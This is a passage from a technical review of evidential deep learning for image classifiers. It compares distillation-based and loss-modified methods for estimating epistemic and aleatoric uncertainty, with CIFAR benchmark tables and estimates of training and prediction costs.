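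Most photographs in CIFAR-10 clearly show one class, so the two scores should usually agree there, and the published results fit this. In the Posterior Network's original results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with the small encoder, total evidence and top probability both scored 72.8. In the active learning test on CIFAR-10, choosing images by the epistemic score gave 79.5 and by the aleatoric score 79.6. On the letters, vacuity and the total score, which for this model is a stand-in, both gave 88.0.

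A stricter test would use images whose ambiguity has been measured. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the spread of those labels shows how ambiguous each image is to people. Hofman and colleagues included this and similar datasets in their benchmark, but used them only for methods that output sets of distributions or sets of labels. They did not check whether an evidential network's aleatoric score rises, or whether its vacuity stays low, on images that people disagree about.

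## Attempts to repair evidential uncertainty

An evidential network has to output a spread of possible predictions, but it learns from single labels, which contain no such spread. Some researchers supply the spread by training many ordinary networks and teaching one network to reproduce the differences between their predictions. Others keep the single labels and change the loss or give it a new justification.

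### Copying the spread of an ensemble

Ordinary distillation trains one network, the student, to copy the average prediction of an ensemble, and so discards the disagreement between the members. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* keeps it. Each of M members predicts class probabilities for every training image, so each image comes with M probability vectors p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾. The student outputs a Dirichlet and learns to make those vectors likely under it:

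loss = −(1/M) Σₘ ln Dir(p⁽ᵐ⁾; α),

where Dir(p; α) is the Dirichlet's density at p. Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the ensemble's spread to the student's Dirichlet.

If three members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the loss is lowest at about Beta(21.5, 9.2), with a total evidence of 31. If they instead give 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, the best total evidence is about 3,150. The evidence depends on how closely the members agree, so it can differ between inputs and between training sets, unlike the fixed target set by λ. The scoring-rule objection also doesn't apply, because the student learns from a sample of probabilities instead of single outcomes.

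The student is difficult to train because its Dirichlet initially barely overlaps with the ensemble's predictions. On a typical training image, nearly all ensemble members give the correct class a probability close to 1, so their predictions cluster in one corner of the triangle, while the untrained student's Dirichlet is centred in the middle. The remedy is to divide the logits of both ensemble and student by a temperature above 1, which moves both towards the middle, and to lower the temperature to 1 as training proceeds.

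The main experiments used ensembles of 100 networks. The table gives error rates in per cent and AUROC for OOD detection, which used entropy for the single network and mutual information for the rest. In the last column, the student also learned from the ensemble's predictions on extra images, which came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 model and from CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 model.

| Test | Single network | Ensemble of 100 | Distilled | Distilled, extra images |
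|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 8.0 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 91.3 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, error | 30.4 | 26.3 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100 against LSUN | 75.6 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet | 70.5 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 80.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the student kept over half of the ensemble's advantage in OOD detection when trained without extra images, and most of it when trained with them. On CIFAR-10, it gained little without them. The extra images need no labels. Training a Prior Network requires deciding in advance which images count as unfamiliar, whereas the student learns this from the ensemble's disagreement.

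A toy problem with three spiral-shaped classes shows why the extra inputs matter. The student matched the ensemble well near the data, but farther out it had patches of low epistemic uncertainty. Adding a ring of distant inputs, with the ensemble's predictions for them, removed the patches. The loss constrains the student only on its training inputs, so distillation does not solve the problem of direct parameterisation elsewhere.

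The Dirichlet is also a poor fit for some ensembles. On unfamiliar images, the student was consistently more uncertain than the ensemble it was trained to match, probably because the members' predictions formed a shape that no Dirichlet can match, such as several separate clusters. Minimising the forward KL divergence then tends to produce a Dirichlet wide enough to cover them all. The extra uncertainty did not harm the ranking of inputs, but it kept the student from matching the ensemble's calibration.

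### Teacher and student in one network

*Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) avoids training a separate ensemble. Its method, S2D, passes each image once through the network up to the final layer. It then multiplies the resulting features by several samples of random noise with a mean of 1, and the final layer turns each noisy copy into a softmax prediction. These predictions serve as the ensemble and are trained on the label with cross-entropy. The student uses the same final layer without noise and exponentiates its logits to get Dirichlet parameters.

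Maximising the likelihood directly, as in the previous method, can be unstable. S2D instead softens the noisy predictions with a temperature, fits a Dirichlet to them and trains the student to match it:

loss = cross-entropy of the noisy predictions + μ × KL(fitted Dirichlet ‖ student's Dirichlet),

where μ is a small constant. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) also uses stand-in targets, to extend ensemble distillation to problems with many classes. For S2D, the only added training cost is a few more passes through the final layer.

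On CIFAR-100, S2D raised accuracy from 74.6 to 75.7 per cent and cut the calibration error from about 12 to 2.5 per cent. Its OOD results are harder to interpret. Against SVHN, its mutual information had an AUROC of 81.2, no better than the 81.8 of a plain network's entropy. The improvement came from its aleatoric score, which reached 87.7 but is supposed to measure ambiguity. The student copies a spread that comes from noise whose strength the designers choose, and nothing in the method ties that spread to the amount of training data.

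### Bootstrap distillation

An ordinary ensemble has a related weakness, because its members all train on the same data and so miss the variation that fresh data would bring. Shen and colleagues therefore train 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random subset containing 80 per cent of the training set. A student model then learns from their predictions, with the same loss and falling temperature as in ensemble distillation.

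They call this bootstrap distillation, although the classical bootstrap draws with replacement and theirs doesn't, which changes the width of the spread. For example, a coin might land heads 70 times in 100 tosses. If its true chance of heads is 0.7, the frequency of heads across fresh sets of 100 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.046. Across random subsets of 80 tosses from the recorded set, the standard deviation is only 0.023, because the subsets share most of their tosses. Both figures shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so the spread across subsets falls at the right rate but is half as wide as it should be. Subsets of half the data would give the right width. For neural networks the factor may differ, because random starting weights add to the spread.

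Using subsets probably also makes it easier for a student to learn the ensemble's disagreement from the training set. Ensemble members tend to agree more on images they have trained on than on new ones. With 80 per cent subsets, about 20 of the 100 networks have never seen a given training image, so their predictions for it resemble predictions on new data.

Shen and colleagues repeated their sample-size experiment with the new method. Mutual information on familiar test images fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew, whereas it had stayed almost constant for the ordinary evidential models. This is the most direct evidence that a single network can learn an epistemic score that shrinks with more data, as the definition of epistemic uncertainty requires. They have not proved that the score must approach zero, but they suggest that a proof might start from the idea that a large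 network's prediction is roughly normally distributed, with a variance that shrinks as the data grows.

The benchmark results are less one-sided. The table gives the AUROC for mutual information on CIFAR-10, averaged over the same four OOD sets as in the λ experiment, and two results for CIFAR-100. The last column is the AUROC for distinguishing wrong predictions from right ones using the highest class probability.

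| Method | CIFAR-10, OOD | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 94.3 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Posterior Network | 91.8 | 58.0 | 82.6 |
| Sensoy et al.'s model | 92.9 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| Fisher-EDL | 89.9 | 55.9 | 86.1 |
| Distilled from an ensemble | 93.3 | 65.0 | 85.3 |
| Distilled from dropout | 87.8 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 94.9 | 65.4 | 85.7 |

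On CIFAR-10, bootstrap distillation beat Belief Matching, which needs one training run, by about half a point. The case for distillation is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the student of an ordinary ensemble averaged 75.7 on OOD detection and no evidential model trained on labels alone exceeded 70.6. Shen and colleagues report a similar advantage for bootstrap distillation. They did not include the undistilled ensembles or a plain network, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance was lost in distillation or whether the student beats a simpler baseline.

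The dropout row also understates S2D. Shen and colleagues trained a dropout network, drew 100 predictions from it and then distilled them, whereas Fathullah and Gales trained both parts together.

NatPN's mutual information averaged 20.0 on the CIFAR-10 tests, similar to the reversed ranking it produced in the *probly* benchmark. Its classifier was 83.2 per cent accurate, so classifier failure can't fully explain the result. Differential entropy from the same model averaged 63.0.

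### Relaxing the original loss

Several other repairs start from Sensoy et al.'s model, which adds 1 to the evidence for every class. With K classes, this gives the prior a total weight of W = K. R-EDL treats W as a setting to tune, on the grounds that subjective logic does not require it to equal K, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains. The parameters become

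αₖ = eₖ + W/K, with vacuity W/α₀.

Suppose a ten-class model has 10 pseudo-counts for one class and none for the others. With W = 10, that class has a mean probability of 11/20 = 0.55 and the vacuity is 0.5. With W = 2, the probability is 10.2/12 = 0.85 and the vacuity is 0.17. The effect grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a class needs 998 pseudo-counts to reach a probability of one half when W = 1,000, but only about two when W = 2.

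R-EDL also drops the variance term from the squared-error loss, because that term rewards certainty. Its successor Re-EDL, which *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) introduces, drops the penalty on misleading evidence as well. What remains is the squared error of the mean prediction:

loss = Σₖ (yₖ − αₖ/α₀)².

Re-EDL's loss is an inner loss, so it leaves the evidence undetermined on ambiguous inputs. If an input's label is always the same, more evidence for that label always lowers the loss slightly, so the final amount depends on when training stops. Re-EDL removes the outer loss's reward for certainty on ambiguous inputs, but it doesn't replace it with anything that reflects the amount of data.

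Liu and colleagues report that R-EDL separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images with an AUC-PR of 85.0, compared with 79.1 for Sensoy et al.'s model. CIFAR-10, the familiar data, was the positive class. Classification accuracy also rose from 83.6 to 90.1 per cent, so part of the gain in detection may come from a better classifier.

### A variational derivation

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, object that the original penalty leaves evidence for the correct class unchecked. They treat the class probabilities p as a hidden variable with a flat Dirichlet prior, and the network's Dirichlet as an approximation to the posterior. If the label vector y is a noisy observation of p with normally distributed noise, the evidence lower bound gives

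loss = E[Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)²] + β × KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)),

where E averages over the network's Dirichlet. The first term is Sensoy and colleagues' squared error. The second now covers the whole Dirichlet, including the evidence for the correct class.

The model, VI-EDL, also limits evidence through its architecture. Each class has a learned direction rₖ in feature space, and the evidence depends on the angle between that direction and the image's features z:

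eₖ = softplus(γ × (cos(z, rₖ) − m)), where softplus(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ).

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the evidence for a class cannot exceed softplus(γ(1 − m)). With γ = 10 and m = 0.5, the maximum is 5.0, and features at a right angle to rₖ produce evidence of 0.007. This bound addresses Charpentier and colleagues' objection that directly output evidence has no upper limit. It does not prevent feature collapse, because an unfamiliar image whose features point in a familiar direction still receives full evidence.

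The loss still has a fixed target despite this derivation. Shen and colleagues' theorem covers losses of this form, so the ideal output depends on the class probabilities and β but not on the number of training examples. At β = 0.5, the published setting for CIFAR-10, the loss for an image that clearly belongs to one of the ten classes is lowest when that class receives only about 0.35 pseudo-counts, which gives a mean probability of 0.13 for the class and a vacuity of 0.97. With β = 0.1 and eight classes, the setting for a dataset of blood cell images, the loss is lowest at about six pseudo-counts. A network that reached these values could still classify correctly and rank inputs, but its stated uncertainty would be a poor measure of how many examples supported a prediction.

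Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on prediction error and conclude that adding 1 to the evidence is optimal. The bound grows with the total prior weight, and they require each class's weight to be at least 1, so by construction the bound is smallest when every weight is 1. That restriction excludes the small priors that R-EDL permits. The bound also concerns prediction error on new data, so a model can satisfy it and still estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly.

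With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the out-of-distribution set, VI-EDL reached an AUROC of 93.6, compared with 90.9 for Re-EDL and 87.3 for an ensemble of five. With CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set, VI-EDL scored 87.6 and Re-EDL scored 87.4. These margins partly reflect weak baselines. The plain network was 82.9 per cent accurate, almost ten points below VI-EDL, and scored 72.7 against CIFAR-100. In the *probly* benchmark, a plain ResNet-18 scored 87.2 against CIFAR-100, about as well as VI-EDL.

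The gains were larger on blood cells. VI-EDL scored between 72.0 and 77.5 against three other kinds of medical image, where NatPN, the next best on each, scored between 62.8 and 68.4. Sensoy et al.'s model scored between 15.3 and 43.0, so it rated most of the other images as more familiar than blood cells. Tang and colleagues attribute this to unusually large feature values in medical images, which an ordinary final layer turns into evidence. Their explanation fits the result, since the cosine layer ignores the size of the features.

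### A generalised Bayesian account

Liu and colleagues reach a similar loss from their tempered form of Bayes' rule. Their account places the earlier variants in one framework: R-EDL changes the strength of the prior, while other variants change how much each label counts or which evidence the penalty covers. They then propose a model of their own, GEDL, which applies the KL penalty to the whole Dirichlet and lets the prior's weight depend on the total evidence E:

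W = (K + C × K × E)/(1 + K × E).

With ten classes and C = 2, W is 10 when there is no evidence, 2.7 after one pseudo-count and 2.1 after ten. The model can therefore output a flat Dirichlet for unfamiliar inputs without a heavy prior diluting its other predictions. This is a practical compromise, but W changes with the evidence, and a prior is usually set beforehand.

GEDL also replaces the usual schedule for λ with one that depends on the total evidence accumulated during training. But at any moment, the same λ applies to every input, no matter how many training examples resemble it. Liu and colleagues thus reinterpret the fixed-target objection instead of removing it. Like R-EDL and VI-EDL, GEDL learns from single labels, and the scoring-rule result applies to all three.

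For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting SVHN images as out-of-distribution, GEDL's vacuity had an AUC-PR of 92.6, compared with 85.0 for R-EDL, but GEDL's result had a standard deviation of 6.0 between runs. With CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, GEDL scored 85.4, below R-EDL's 87.7. Liu and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers or computed them from published models, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

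### What each method costs

Distillation moves an ensemble's computation from prediction to training. The table lists the number of complete training runs, passes needed to record the ensemble's predictions, and passes for each new input.

| Method | Training runs | Recording passes per training image | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Distilled from five | 6 | 5 | 1 |
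| Bootstrap distillation, 100 subsets | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| S2D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Posterior Network | 1 | 0 | 1, plus one density per class |

Fathullah and Gales distilled five S2D models into a single Dirichlet network. It took 2.3 milliseconds per image, the same as one network, while an ensemble of five took 11.5. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 77.7 per cent, compared with 74.6 for a single plain network and 79.3 for the plain ensemble. Using its mutual information to detect SVHN images gave an AUROC of 87.6, compared with 85.0 for the plain ensemble.

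Suppose one training run takes ten hours on the same machine. Distilling an ensemble of five adds one run and saves 9.2 milliseconds per prediction, so the time saved makes up for the extra run after about 3.9 million predictions. Recording the ensemble's predictions for 50,000 training images adds only about ten minutes.

Bootstrap distillation takes much longer to make up for its extra training. It trains 100 networks, each on 80 per cent of the data, and then a student. Together these take about as much compute as 81 full training runs, or 76 more than the ensemble. With the same compute saved per prediction, it makes up the difference after about 300 million predictions. Using fewer subsets would reduce the training, but Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 and found that detection improved with the number, especially on CIFAR-100.

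The Posterior Network needs five fewer training runs than a network distilled from five others, which saves 50 hours in this example, but its predictions are slightly slower. In Charpentier and colleagues' timings with ten classes, it took about 44 per cent longer than a Prior Network. If the same ratio held here, each prediction would take an extra millisecond, and after about 180 million predictions the distilled network would have taken less time overall, including training.
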